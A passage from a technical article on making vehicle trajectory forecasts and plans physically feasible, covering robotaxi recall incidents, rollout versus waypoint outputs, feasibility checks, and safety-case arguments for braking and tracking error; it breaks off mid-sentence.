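On March 23, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, rear-ended an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report's *A Cruise robotaxi seemingly rear-ended a bus in San Francisco*. Cruise updated all its vehicles within two days and recalled the earlier software, which had been running on 300 of them.

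In this crash, the software correctly assumed that the two sections of a bus move together, but it relied on an estimate of the front section, which it could not detect, even though it could detect the rear section braking. A better model of the joint might therefore not have prevented the crash. The link has to work in both directions, so that a slowing rear section also lowers the estimated speed of the front. To test this, an engineer can take recordings of braking buses, delete the detections of the front section and check how soon the forecast shows the bus slowing down.

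Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a different problem in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards straight along a shared turn lane, at an angle that left part of the pickup in the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. Neither car had passengers and nobody was hurt, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), which attributes the wrong prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup. The company began updating its fleet nine days later, and the recall covered 444 vehicles.

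Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its filing with the US road safety regulator, adds that the pickup was at an angle because the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned well to one side. When a tow truck drives straight, those wheels have to roll in its direction of travel, so the pickup settles at a constant angle to the truck, equal to the wheels' steering angle. If that angle were 15° and the axle were 4 m from the hitch, the far end of the pickup would be about 1 m to the side.

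Neither company says whether its predictor output waypoints or commands, so the recalls are not evidence against rollouts specifically. But a simple rollout would mispredict the towed pickup. If the pickup moved at 5 m/s with its body at the same 15° angle to its direction of travel, a rollout started along the body's axis would put it 3.9 m to the side after three seconds, clear of a lane it was still blocking. Each new forecast would repeat the error, because the angle persists. Software can detect such a vehicle by comparing its heading with its direction of travel over the past second. Independent position errors of 5 cm blur that direction by less than 1° at 5 m/s but by 8° at 0.5 m/s, so the test needs a minimum distance travelled. It must also allow for ordinary turns, in which a car's centre moves at an angle to its heading.

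### Models too simple for the manoeuvre

A motion model can allow every kind of motion a car makes and still give the network too few commands to describe a manoeuvre. Suppose a car drives 10 m straight, turns left through 90° on a radius of 8 m and drives another 10 m straight. A single arc of 18 m radius has the same start, end and final heading, but it cuts the corner by 4.1 m and may cross the pavement. The final displacement error can still be zero, so an engineer should look for corner cutting in the middle of the horizon and count predicted positions outside the road.

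Cui and colleagues tested a network that described each forecast by a constant acceleration in x and y. At six seconds, its average position error was only 4% higher than the command network's, but its heading error averaged 31°. In a right turn, its predicted path cut the corner and overshot. It also predicted at one point that a car braking for a red light would begin to reverse.

A missed manoeuvre can look like a fault in the motion model when the cause is the network. Abouelazm and colleagues compared three versions of a forecasting network on left U-turns, a manoeuvre missing from the training data. The best of six trajectories had a final error of 20.2 m for the version that outputs positions and 28.0 m for the one that uses a unicycle rollout. A unicycle model can easily produce a U-turn, so the constraint alone does not explain the miss. The rollout version's best trajectory was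 no better than its most probable one, which suggests that none of the other five was a U-turn either. The paper does not give the number of U-turns tested, so these figures may rest on very few.

Their own version reduced the error to 3.8 m while keeping limits on acceleration and curvature. Software first extracts from the map the left and right boundaries of every direction the vehicle may take. The network then chooses a path between each pair of boundaries and an acceleration for each time step. A rule called pure pursuit steers towards a point up to 10 m ahead on that path, using

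curvature = 2 × sideways distance to the point / 10²

The map supplies the U-turn as a candidate, so the network does not have to generate it. However, the sideways distance in the rule cannot exceed 10 m, so the curvature never exceeds 0.2 per metre and the stated cap of 0.3 has no effect. This limit suits most cars but rules out the tightest turns of small cars and bicycles.

### Remedies and what they do to the guarantee

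**Correcting the starting state** keeps the guarantee, but the guarantee then applies from the corrected state instead of the measured one. A network can output a small correction to the measured speed and heading, limited to perhaps 0.5 m/s and 3°, and start the rollout from there. The engineer should state how far the corrected state may lie from the measured one. The software can instead sample several starting states from the tracker's uncertainty and roll out each one. Both methods suit forecasts of other vehicles. A plan for the ego vehicle should start from the car's measured state, or the tracking controller will respond to the jump between that state and the start of the plan.

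**A separate motion model for each class of road user** makes the guarantee depend on correct classification. Baden and colleagues use one model for vehicles and cyclists and another for pedestrians, and articulated vehicles could have a third. When the class is uncertain, the software can roll out the candidates under each model. For anything unrecognised, it can use a point that accelerates in any direction up to the grip limit. This covers skids, trailers and towed vehicles, but the guarantee soon rules out very little. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the point can deviate from constant velocity by 3.9 m after one second and by 141 m after six.

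**Learned residuals** are corrections that a neural network or a simpler fitted model adds to a physics model. The residual in *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (2026) starts at zero, so training begins from the pure bicycle model and gradually adds effects such as suspension movement. *DynSSM* (2026) multiplies its residual by a learned gate between 0 and 1 and by a fixed scale, to keep it secondary to the physics model. *Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless* (2026) corrects the velocities of a kinematic bicycle model and clamps the correction, because the linear fit behind it is reliable only in part of the driving range. *A Universal Vehicle-Trailer Navigation System with Neural Kinematics and Online Residual Learning* (2025) retrains its residual during driving, using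 a sliding window of recent motion.

The effect on the guarantee depends on where the residual enters. If it adjusts the command before the software applies the limits, the guarantee still holds in full. The residual can then correct a steering offset or understeer, but it cannot represent a skid. A residual that adjusts the state after the physics step can represent a skid, but it also allows sideways motion. Bounding this residual gives a weaker guarantee, and the bound has to be very tight. At 15 m/s, a permitted sideways correction of 0.2 m/s can move the car 1.2 m in six seconds, while a permitted yaw-rate correction of 0.02 rad/s can move it 5.4 m.

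*Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that infers a command from each pair of successive predicted states and recomputes the later state with known physics plus a learned residual. The result is consistent with that learned model by construction, but this does not show that it matches the real vehicle. The software then reduces limit violations by adjusting the command in a limited number of steps, so some violations may remain. On recorded vehicle trajectories, the mismatch with a kinematic bicycle model fell from about 0.17 to 0.007 per step, but the average displacement error rose by a factor of 1.57 to 1.83. Yu and colleagues attribute this trade-off to correcting one step at a time, which can make each step more plausible but the whole trajectory worse.

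**Soft limits** penalize commands outside a set range instead of forbidding them, so the network can predict a driver who brakes harder than expected. The trajectory still follows the motion model, but the limits are no longer guaranteed, and the engineer has to measure and report how far predictions exceed them. Adding a hard limit at the edge of what is physically possible keeps a useful part of the guarantee. Soft limits don't help with trailers or skids, because the motion model's equations can't represent that motion whatever the limits are.

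**A second predictor without a turning constraint** can predict motion that the rollout misses. The simplest one holds the measured velocity constant and ignores the heading. It correctly forecasts the motion of a pickup that is towed straight ahead while pointing at an angle. It is also a reasonable choice for pedestrians, for whom Gadzhiev and Morochko found constant velocity more accurate than their neural network.

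The software can weight the two predictors by how well each has recently forecast the vehicle's motion. Suppose it starts with 95% on the rollout and 5% on the second predictor, and expects errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each direction. Over the past second, the rollout was off by 0.8 m and the second predictor by 0.2 m. Under a Gaussian error model, the observed motion was exp((0.8² − 0.2²) / (2 × 0.3²)) = 28 times as likely under the second predictor, so its weight rises to 60%. After another second with the same errors, it reaches 98%. The guarantee covers only the rollout's trajectories, so each forecast needs a label showing which predictor made it. The planner should receive the two forecasts separately, not averaged.

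## Keeping waypoint outputs and making them feasible by other means

A team with a working waypoint network may not want to retrain it to output commands. The team can instead penalise infeasible waypoints during training, repair or replace them before the car moves, or let the tracking controller follow them as closely as the car can. Most of these methods need a test of whether a list of waypoints is feasible, and that test is easy to get wrong.

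### Checking waypoints by differences

A rollout produces speed, heading and curvature along with the positions. With waypoints alone, the software has to infer them from the gaps between points. It draws a straight line from each waypoint to the next and calculates:

speed = length of the line / time step

heading at a waypoint = average direction of the lines before and after it

acceleration = change in speed between the two lines / time step

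curvature = change in direction between the two lines, in radians / their average length

lateral acceleration = average speed² × curvature

The table applies this to the example car's braking left turn. The waypoints are half a second apart, at (0, 0), (4.72, 0.45), (8.81, 1.60), (12.35, 3.45) and (15.65, 5.91) m. In the first row, the "before" values are the car's measured speed and heading, and the software divides by half a time step and half a line length.

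| Time | Speed before and after | Direction before and after | Acceleration | Curvature | Lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0, 9.5 m/s | 0°, 5.4° | −2.1 m/s² | 0.040 per m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 9.5, 8.5 m/s | 5.4°, 15.7° | −2.0 m/s² | 0.040 per m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 8.5, 8.0 m/s | 15.7°, 27.6° | −1.0 m/s² | 0.050 per m | 3.4 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 8.0, 8.2 m/s | 27.6°, 36.7° | +0.5 m/s² | 0.039 per m | 2.6 m/s² |

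The commands that produced these waypoints included a curvature of 0.06 per metre in the third step, but the check gives 0.05. Differences between waypoints average neighbouring commands and understate short peaks, so the check's limits need a margin. Without the first row, which uses the measured starting state, the check would miss the hardest cornering in the manoeuvre and would pass a plan whose first waypoint the car cannot reach.

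Shorter time steps reduce the averaging but amplify small position errors. Suppose a car drives straight, the network outputs waypoints at 10 Hz, and one waypoint lies 2 cm too far left.

| Speed | Error in direction | False curvature | False lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 11.3° | 3.9 per m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 2.3° | 0.16 per m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 1.1° | 0.04 per m | 4.0 m/s² |

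At 1 m/s, the waypoints are 10 cm apart, so a 2 cm error turns the path by 11° and then back again. The apparent curvature is about 20 times the example car's limit, although the car is driving straight ahead. The false lateral acceleration is the same at every speed and equals the car's limit. Jerk is even more sensitive to errors. At 10 Hz, an error of 1 cm along the path changes the computed jerk by up to 30 m/s³, but with half-second steps it changes it by only up to 0.24 m/s³. Violation rates from networks with different time steps are therefore not comparable.

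*Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) avoids part of the problem by testing only curvature, on the grounds that discrete positions do not give accurate speeds and accelerations. It fits smooth curves through the waypoints and rejects any trajectory with a turning radius below 3 m. At least 16.5% of the trajectories from each unconstrained network failed, but the false curvature in the table would also fail this test.

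A better remedy is to measure curvature over a minimum distance, because the false curvature is about twice the position error divided by the square of the spacing between points. With a 2 cm error and points at least 1.4 m apart, the false curvature falls to about 0.02 per metre, a tenth of the example car's limit. If the whole plan covers less than that distance, the software should hold the heading constant. However, the check can no longer detect a real kink shorter than 1.4 m.

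### Penalties during training

A training penalty adds a cost to the loss whenever the predicted waypoints break a limit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeaXDrive*, applied one to a diffusion planner. Such networks usually learn to predict the noise in a noisy trajectory, and noise has no meaningful curvature. Wang and colleagues made the network predict the noise-free trajectory instead and added:

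penalty = average over all waypoints of max(|curvature| − limit, 0)²

The curvature limit is either 0.166 per metre (the tightest turn of the car that recorded the data) or 6 m/s² divided by speed squared, whichever is lower. To steady the curvature estimate, the software first smooths the positions and sets a minimum length for each line.

| Version | Scenes with a curvature violation | NAVSIM score |
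|---|---|---|
| Network predicts noise | 11.36% | 85.3 |
| Network predicts the trajectory | 7.51% | 86.6 |
| With curvature penalty | 0.13% | 86.6 |
| With penalty and road-edge guidance | 0.88% | 88.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the score | 5.79% | 90.6 |
| Or reinforcement learning on score and curvature | 2.40% | 90.0 |

The penalty cut violations to 16 of about 12,100 scenes without lowering the driving score. Without the penalty, 74% of violations occurred below 2 m/s, where a small wobble is enough to fail the test, so much of the improvement probably comes from removing jitter. The test also uses the same curvature formula as the penalty and does not cover acceleration or braking.

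The later rows show that further changes can easily reduce the benefit. Road-edge guidance pushes waypoints sideways towards the road while the network generates them. It cut the share of plans that leave the road from 5.06% to 2.54%, but bent some paths too sharply. Reinforcement learning on the benchmark score then raised violations more than sixfold, because that score hardly depends on curvature. Anyone who relies on a training penalty therefore has to repeat the feasibility test after every later change to the network. The penalty adds no computing time in the car, and the guidance adds about 20 ms to a planner that takes 349 ms.

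### Adjusting the plan before the car executes it

A check before execution can change the plan instead of just rejecting it. In *PlanRL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a network to drive in the CARLA simulator. The network chooses an acceleration and a sideways target up to 3.5 m from the route. Software then connects the car's current sideways position to the target with a fifth-order polynomial spanning one second, and a simple controller follows the resulting trajectory.

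Before drawing the curve, the software calculates how far the car could move sideways at a constant acceleration of 3 m/s². If the car starts with no sideways speed, it can move ½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 m in one second. If the target is further to the side than that, the software replaces it with the 1.5 m point and lets the car arrive there still moving sideways.

This check limits the distance but not the acceleration along the curve. A polynomial that starts and ends with no sideways motion has a peak acceleration of 5.77 × distance / time². A shift of 1.4 m passes the check but peaks at 8.1 m/s², well over the stated 3 m/s². A request for 2 m, which the software cuts to 1.5 m, peaks at only 4.1 m/s² because the car does not have to stop its sideways motion by the end. The check also does not account for forward speed, so a path that slides a stationary car 1.4 m to the side would pass.

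The check is still useful, since without it a requested shift of 3.5 m would need an acceleration of 20 m/s². On 76 simulated routes, the check raised the share completed without a terminal infraction from 61% to 67%. Collisions with other vehicles barely changed, at 0.34 and 0.31 per kilometre, but the car got stuck less often, 0.04 times per kilometre instead of 0.21. Planning takes 1.1 ms. For the check to guarantee feasibility, the software would have to evaluate the finished curve at many points, including its curvature at the planned speed, and shorten the shift until every point passes.

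### Replacing the plan with a fallback

An older approach discards a failed plan. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Toyota's self-driving division drove in downtown San Francisco. Software checked each plan from a neural network for excessive acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering changes, for traffic violations, and for likely collisions. If the plan failed, the software generated a set of simple manoeuvres along the lane, such as keeping speed, keeping distance or stopping hard. It applied the same checks to these manoeuvres and executed the one closest to the network's plan.

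In simulation, the fallback cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles and uncomfortable braking events from 312.8 to 24.2, but cases where the car fell well behind the recorded driver rose from 213.9 to 277.0. These figures are weak evidence about repairing waypoints, because the network already output jerk and curvature, which a unicycle model converted into a trajectory. Most of the avoided collisions must have come from the collision checks, which a network that outputs commands needs just as much.

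Replacement guarantees that the executed plan has passed the checks if at least one candidate passes, so the system also needs a rule for when none does. It can also cause frequent switching between plans, and rejecting a plan over a 2 cm wobble can make the car brake unnecessarily. The check's errors at low speed therefore matter more for replacement than for a training penalty.

### Projection by optimisation

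Projection looks for the feasible trajectory closest to the waypoints:

minimise Σ (position − waypoint)², subject to the motion model and the limits

If the solver enforces the motion model and the limits exactly, the projected trajectory is a rollout and has the same guarantee as any other rollout. But the closest feasible trajectory may be dangerous. Suppose the waypoints require a car travelling at 10 m/s to stop within 4 m. At a braking limit of 8 m/s², the car needs 6.25 m, so projection moves the stopping point 2.25 m forward, perhaps into the car ahead. The software therefore has to check for collisions after projection.

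Many systems replace the hard limits with penalties, which makes the optimisation problem easier to solve. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors of VaVAM, a driving network that outputs waypoints, cluster in the middle of its plans. The predicted car overlapped another vehicle at 1.2% of first waypoints, 8.2% of those at 2.5 s and 3.5% of final ones. The paper's optimiser therefore keeps the final waypoint and the car's last few actual positions fixed, and moves only the points between them. It minimises a weighted sum of three terms: changes in velocity and turning from step to step, sharp turns, and distance from the original waypoints.

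Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a difference check that set limits on yaw rate, yaw acceleration, acceleration and jerk. The closed-loop score comes from 34 scenes in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs camera images from real drives.

| Network | Waypoints over a limit | Average change in position error | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | 44% → 0% | −0.03 m | 23.1 → 39.6 |
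| UniAD | 16% → 0% | +0.03 m | 27.8 → 37.3 |

UniAD's plans moved slightly further from the recorded driving, but the car drove much better. The optimiser improved all six networks that Zhang and colleagues tested across two simulators, without retraining any of them. It took a median of 20.7 ms on a processor.

The optimisation includes none of the limits, so the measured 0% is not guaranteed. If the final waypoint is out of reach, moving the earlier points cannot make the path feasible. The penalty on sharp turns also depends on speed, since it applies only when the cross product of two neighbouring lines exceeds 0.5 m². With half-second steps, it never applies below 1.4 m/s, while at 10 m/s it applies to any turn of more than about 1° per step. In an ordinary bend, the penalty could make the path cut the corner, and the optimiser has no map with which to detect this.

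When the limits are hard, the solver may find no plan that meets them. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Real-Time Highway Trajectory Planning via Hybrid Learning-Optimization Frameworks*, used a network to predict only the car's speed and computed the path by constrained optimisation. The solver found a plan in every planning cycle in 97.0% of 6,900 highway scenarios. In the other 3%, the car would need a fallback. A cycle took 54 ms on average, including 11 ms for the solver.

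The hard limits also have to be tight enough to exclude paths the vehicle can't drive. Lu and colleagues limit the path's second derivative, which is close to its curvature on a nearly straight course, to 3 per metre. That permits a turning radius of 33 cm. In their examples, the path stays drivable because the objective also rewards smoothness, which is a soft preference rather than a hard limit.

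### Smooth curves and fixed sets of trajectories

A network can output the coefficients of a polynomial or spline instead of separate points. This removes jitter, so acceleration and curvature change gradually. *Flash* (Antonello, Dobre and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a curve can still be infeasible; the 1.4 m shift above is an example. However, the feasibility check is more reliable because software can calculate a polynomial's derivatives exactly instead of estimating them from differences.

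Alternatively, the network can choose from a list of trajectories that engineers checked in advance. Each trajectory is then feasible, but only from the starting speed and curvature they checked. A car at 5 m/s cannot follow a trajectory that begins at 10 m/s, so the system needs a separate list for each range of starting speeds and curvatures. Each list needs about 600 trajectories to have an endpoint within 1 m of every position in a 60 by 20 m area, even with only one path to each endpoint.

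Abouelazm and colleagues criticise methods that take their list of candidate trajectories from recordings, because such a list has limited resolution and may not suit road layouts missing from the recordings. The list can also contain infeasible motion, which appears in more than a quarter of the Argoverse 2 recordings. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* uses a vehicle model to generate new candidates for each scene, and its network only ranks them. This fits the list to the road and the vehicle's starting state, but requires running a planner for every predicted vehicle.

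### What a tracking controller hides

Every car that drives from waypoints has a tracking controller, and the motion it produces is always feasible because a real car performs it. The other methods can still be useful because the car will deviate from the planned path if it cannot drive it.

Suppose the waypoints describe a left turn of 10 m radius at 10 m/s, which needs 10 m/s² of lateral acceleration. If the controller holds the speed and stays within the example car's limit of 4 m/s², the car follows a 25 m radius. After one second, the car is at (9.7, 2.0) m instead of the planned (8.4, 4.6) m. It is almost 3 m away from its planned position, on a path that the planner never checked for collisions.

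NAVSIM's comfort score is calculated from the motion after tracking, so it can be high despite this fault. Wang and colleagues list a score of 100 out of 100 for another diffusion planner, ReCogDrive, after reinforcement learning, even though 15.5% of its trajectories broke the curvature limit.

Software can test how closely the car would follow the waypoints by simulating the controller before the car moves. It feeds the waypoints to the controller, applies the controller's commands to a motion model, and checks the simulated path for collisions. It can reject the plan if the simulated car strays more than, say, 0.3 m from the waypoints. The check needs models of both the controller and the car, and errors in either make it less reliable.

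### Putting a simulated controller inside the predictor

A forecaster can use the same idea for other vehicles. *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021) replaced the output layer of a forecasting network with a pure-pursuit controller. The network predicts where the vehicle is headed, and the simulated controller computes how it gets there. The output is a rollout, although the network does not predict steering.

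*Flash* takes a vehicle's path from the map (for example, the centre of a neighbouring lane) and uses small neural networks to predict how far the vehicle will have travelled after each of the next five seconds. A simulated controller then drives a kinematic bicycle model along the path, with acceleration capped at 6 m/s² and jerk at 10 m/s³. On about 840,000 highway samples, the acceleration cap took effect 38 times and the jerk cap 241,000 times, so the predicted acceleration was nearly always plausible but often changed too abruptly. The caps had little effect on accuracy. A forecast takes about 5.5 ms per vehicle.

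The guarantee in *Flash* does not cover tyre grip. The system makes trajectories with high lateral acceleration less probable but does not exclude them. A peak of 5 m/s² multiplies a trajectory's probability by 0.08, but the system then rescales all the probabilities, so if every candidate corners hard, the most probable forecast does too.

Abouelazm and colleagues use paths between the road boundaries, which give the network more freedom than a lane centre. They found at least one infeasible step in 89.1% of the trajectories from the waypoint version and in none from their own. The final error of their version's best of six trajectories was 1.82 m, compared with 1.71 m for waypoints and 2.01 m for a plain unicycle rollout, so using the road boundaries recovered most of the accuracy lost by the plain rollout.

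The boundaries help most on unfamiliar roads. In 100 scenes where the roads had been bent but were still drivable, 66% of the waypoint trajectories left the road at some point, compared with 1% of those constrained by the boundaries. The network needs a correct map, and it cannot predict that a driver will cross the boundary to get round a parked lorry.

### Separate outputs for path and speed

A timed waypoint specifies both where the car goes and when it gets there. If the car is waiting at a red light, all its timed waypoints are in the same place and contain no information about steering. *PlanT 2.0* avoids this by predicting 20 equally spaced path points for steering and eight timed waypoints for speed. Equal spacing also prevents small position errors from causing large changes in direction at low speed. With points 1 m apart, a 2 cm sideways error turns the path by 1.1° whether the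 car is moving at 10 m/s or standing still.

*PlanT 2.0* compares three outputs on long simulated routes in CARLA, each with three ways of generating the points. The table gives the best generator's driving score, with the standard deviation over three training runs, and the average score over all three generators.

| Output | Score, best generator | Score, average | Vehicle collision rate, best generator |
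|---|---|---|---|
| Timed waypoints only | 8.1 ± 6.5 | 8.9 | 0.95 |
| Path points and a speed class | 21.3 ± 8.3 | 17.8 | 0.59 |
| Path points and timed waypoints | 28.6 ± 2.9 | 24.2 | 0.40 |

Separating path and speed clearly helped, but not in every combination. With one generator, path points and a speed class scored 10.2, slightly below the 11.3 for waypoints alone. Path points combined with timed waypoints scored higher than waypoints alone with all three generators.

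None of this guarantees feasibility, since the network can still predict a kinked path or too high a speed for a bend. But separate path and speed outputs make excessive speed easy to correct. At each path point, the software can cap the speed at √(lateral limit / curvature). For the example car at a curvature of 0.1 per metre, the cap is √(4 / 0.1) = 6.3 m/s. The software must also work backwards along the path so that the car brakes early enough to meet each cap.

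The timed waypoints still contain assumptions about the vehicle. They show the speed the network predicts for the car, not a target speed, and a car with weaker brakes may not match them. *PlanT 2.0* also does not give the network the car's current speed. In a test with a pedestrian crossing the road, a higher speed limit moved the predicted stopping point closer to the pedestrian. The network seemed to estimate the car's speed from the limit and therefore predict a longer stopping distance. A rollout from the measured speed would not need that estimate.

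### The alternatives compared

The costs below come from different computers and cover different parts of each system, so they indicate only rough size.

| Method | Guarantee | Computing cost in the car | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty (*FeaXDrive*) | soft encouragement | none | later training or guidance brings violations back |
| Adjusted target (*PlanRL*) | hard for the distance moved, none for the curve | 1.1 ms for planning | acceleration along the curve exceeds the limit |
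| Rule-based fallback (*SafetyNet*) | hard, if a candidate passes | generating and checking candidates | overcautious driving, or no candidate passes |
| Optimisation with penalties (Zhang and colleagues) | soft encouragement | 21 ms | final waypoint out of reach, corners cut |
| Optimisation with hard limits (Lu and colleagues) | hard, if the solver succeeds | 54 ms for the whole cycle | no solution, or limits set too loosely |
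| Polynomial or spline | none, but easier to check | very small | smooth curve that is too sharp for the speed |
| Fixed set of trajectories | hard for the checked starting states | scoring hundreds or thousands of candidates | no candidate fits the road or the manoeuvre |
| Tracking controller alone | none for the plan | 0.6 ms in *PlanRL* | car leaves the path that the planner checked |
| Simulated controller in the predictor (*Flash*, Abouelazm and colleagues) | hard for the limits it enforces | 5.5 ms per vehicle in *Flash* | wrong map, or motion that leaves the mapped paths |
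| Separate path and speed (*PlanT 2.0*) | none, but easier to check | very small | kinked path, or speed too high for the bend |

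## Using the feasibility guarantee in a safety case

Before the car carries out a plan, software checks it for collisions by comparing the planned positions with the places where other road users may be. This check is useful only if the car follows the plan. A feasibility guarantee, whether from a command rollout or a hard check on waypoints, removes one source of error by ruling out plans the car cannot drive. The car may still stray from a feasible plan, and the safety case has to show how far.

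### The argument for the ego vehicle

The overall claim is that the car stays within a stated distance of its planned positions and that the collision check allows for this distance. Four narrower claims support it. The distances in the table are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every plan obeys the motion model and the stated limits | proof by induction; tests of the code that enforces the limits | the measured starting state is right |
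| The car can carry out every command within those limits | braking and cornering tests with different loads and surfaces | friction, load, slope, working brakes |
| The controller keeps the car within 0.3 m of the plan sideways and 3 m along it | comparison of planned and driven positions | delays and disturbances no larger than in the tests |
| The collision check allows for these distances | inspection of the margins in the code | the sensors locate obstacles correctly |

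The guarantee proves only the claim about the motion model and the limits, but it makes the next two claims testable. Without limits, the tracking controller could receive any path, and no test programme could cover every possibility. The limits let engineers test the controller over a known range of speeds, accelerations and curvatures, including combinations of extreme values.

The tests need to count manoeuvres rather than plans. A planner that runs ten times a second produces 10,000 plans in 17 minutes, but successive plans are nearly identical and add little evidence. If none of n independent manoeuvres exceeds the stated distance, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 hard stops without a failure support a rate below 1%.

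The distance along the path is usually the larger one. Suppose the car brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² on a dry road, which takes 25 m. A speed reading that is 0.2 m/s too low adds 0.5 m, and a brake that responds 0.1 s later than modelled adds 2 m. Error in the car's measured position adds 0.2 m, and controller error adds 0.3 m. The total is 3 m, so the collision check should require 28 m of clear road.

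Simulations used as evidence in a safety case need to apply the same limits on acceleration and jerk as the car. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that their unrestricted networks broke the comfort limits most often just before sharp turns and narrow gaps, where collisions are also most likely. They note that three other simulators, Nocturne, Waymax and GPUDrive, also do not limit acceleration and jerk, so collision rates from those simulators may understate a real car's too.

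### Monitoring the assumptions

Each assumption can fail while the car is driving. The table shows what each failure does to the 25 m stop.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Stopping distance | How to monitor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed is correct | real speed is 20.5 m/s | 26 m | compare wheel speed with satellite and lidar measurements |
| Friction coefficient is at least 0.82 | wet road with 0.4 | 51 m | wheel slip, rain sensor, temperature, camera |
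| Load is as tested | 25% more mass, same braking force | 31 m | compare drive force with measured acceleration |
| Road is level | 5% downhill slope | 27 m | map and inertial sensor |
| Brakes respond as modelled | 0.3 s extra delay | 31 m | time from command to measured deceleration |
| Controller follows the plan | car drifts off the planned path | depends on the fault | distance between planned and measured position |

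Load affects stopping distance mainly when the brakes limit how hard the vehicle can slow down, as they can on a full lorry. If the tyres set the limit, extra weight also presses them harder onto the road, so the stopping distance hardly changes. A trailer also changes the vehicle's dimensions and how it corners. UN Regulation No. 157, the rules of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) for automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers whose system works with a trailer to show how the system detects one.

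Friction is the hardest assumption to monitor because ordinary driving reveals little about it. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² without slipping shows only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.2. To confirm a coefficient of 0.82, it would have to brake at 8 m/s². The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles list rain and snow among the conditions that the system must recognise, but the software cannot determine how slippery the road is just by recognising rain. A monitor can disprove the friction assumption but seldom confirm it, so the default value must be low enough for the worst road the system may operate on.

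### A plan that fails on a wet road

Suppose the software assumes a dry road and plans to brake from 20 m/s at 8 m/s², stopping in 25 m, just short of an obstacle. But the road is wet, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, so the tyres can provide only 3.9 m/s².

| Time after braking starts | Planned position and speed | Actual position and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 9.0 m, 16 m/s | 9.5 m, 18 m/s |
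| 1.0 s | 16 m, 12 m/s | 18 m, 16 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 25 m, stopped | 38 m, 10 m/s |
| 5.1 s | 25 m, stopped | 51 m, stopped |

These positions assume a clear road. With the obstacle in place, the car hits it after about 1.5 s, at 14 m/s (52 km/h). The stated limit of 8 m/s² was wrong for the road, but the proof contains no error because the plan obeyed that limit throughout.

Monitoring the distance between planned and actual positions does not prevent this crash. With a tolerance of 0.3 m, the monitor raises an alarm after 0.4 s. By then the car has travelled about 7 m and still needs 44 m to stop. To stop within 25 m at 3.9 m/s², the car must be travelling no faster than 14 m/s when the emergency begins.

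An engineer can avoid the problem by keeping two braking figures. The software uses the lower one to decide how fast the car may go and how much clear road it needs. This figure might be, say, 3.9 m/s² whenever the road may be wet. In an emergency, the software still requests full braking, and the anti-lock system brakes as hard as the tires' grip on the road allows. The car then stops in the verified distance or less. When the road is in fact dry, the car drives more slowly and leaves longer gaps than it needs to.

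### Feasible plans that are still dangerous

The limits in a rollout describe only the vehicle, not its surroundings, so a plan can satisfy all of them and still cause a collision. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s can drive straight into a pedestrian, or follow a curve of 25 m radius off the road and into a wall, without exceeding any limit.

Collision checks supply the missing information, but they can overlook a collision that occurs between waypoints. A crossing car 4.5 m long, moving at 15 m/s, blocks a path 1.8 m wide for only 0.42 s. Software that compares positions every half second can miss the car, so the check has to cover the time between waypoints too.

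The check must also cover the car's whole outline. Suppose the example car is 1.8 m wide and its front bumper is 3.8 m ahead of the rear axle. In its tightest turn, the middle of the rear axle follows a circle of 5 m radius, but the outer front corner follows one of 7.0 m. A check that widens the rear axle's path by half the car's width reaches a radius of only 5.9 m and misses a strip 1.1 m wide.

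In some states, no feasible plan is safe. If the example car is travelling at 20 m/s and a stationary lorry fills the lane 12 m ahead, the car reaches the lorry within 0.7 s even under full braking. At its lateral limit of 4 m/s², it can move about 1 m sideways in that time, but it needs about 2 m to get past. The rollout still returns a feasible plan, but that plan ends in a collision. A system that checks only its current plan can drive into such a state without breaking any rule.

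### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

To stay out of such states, the software can make sure that the car always has a checked way to stop. The *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, whose rule is to keep the last good plan until a new one passes, works on this principle. One version runs as follows:

1. The network proposes a plan.
2. The software takes the part that the car will drive before the next plan arrives and adds a braking manoeuvre to a standstill.
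3. It checks the combined path for feasibility and collisions, using the lower braking figure.
4. If the path passes, the car starts on it and the software stores the stop. Otherwise the car carries out the stop stored earlier.

The argument is again by induction. The car begins at a standstill, and every new plan includes a stop that has passed the checks, so the car always has a checked stop available. This conclusion depends on how the software predicts other road users, since a stored stop is no use if another vehicle moves into its path.

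The rule also sets a speed limit. Suppose the sensors can confirm 40 m of clear road, the next plan arrives in 0.1 s and the brakes take 0.3 s to respond. At 3.9 m/s², the car may travel at no more than v in

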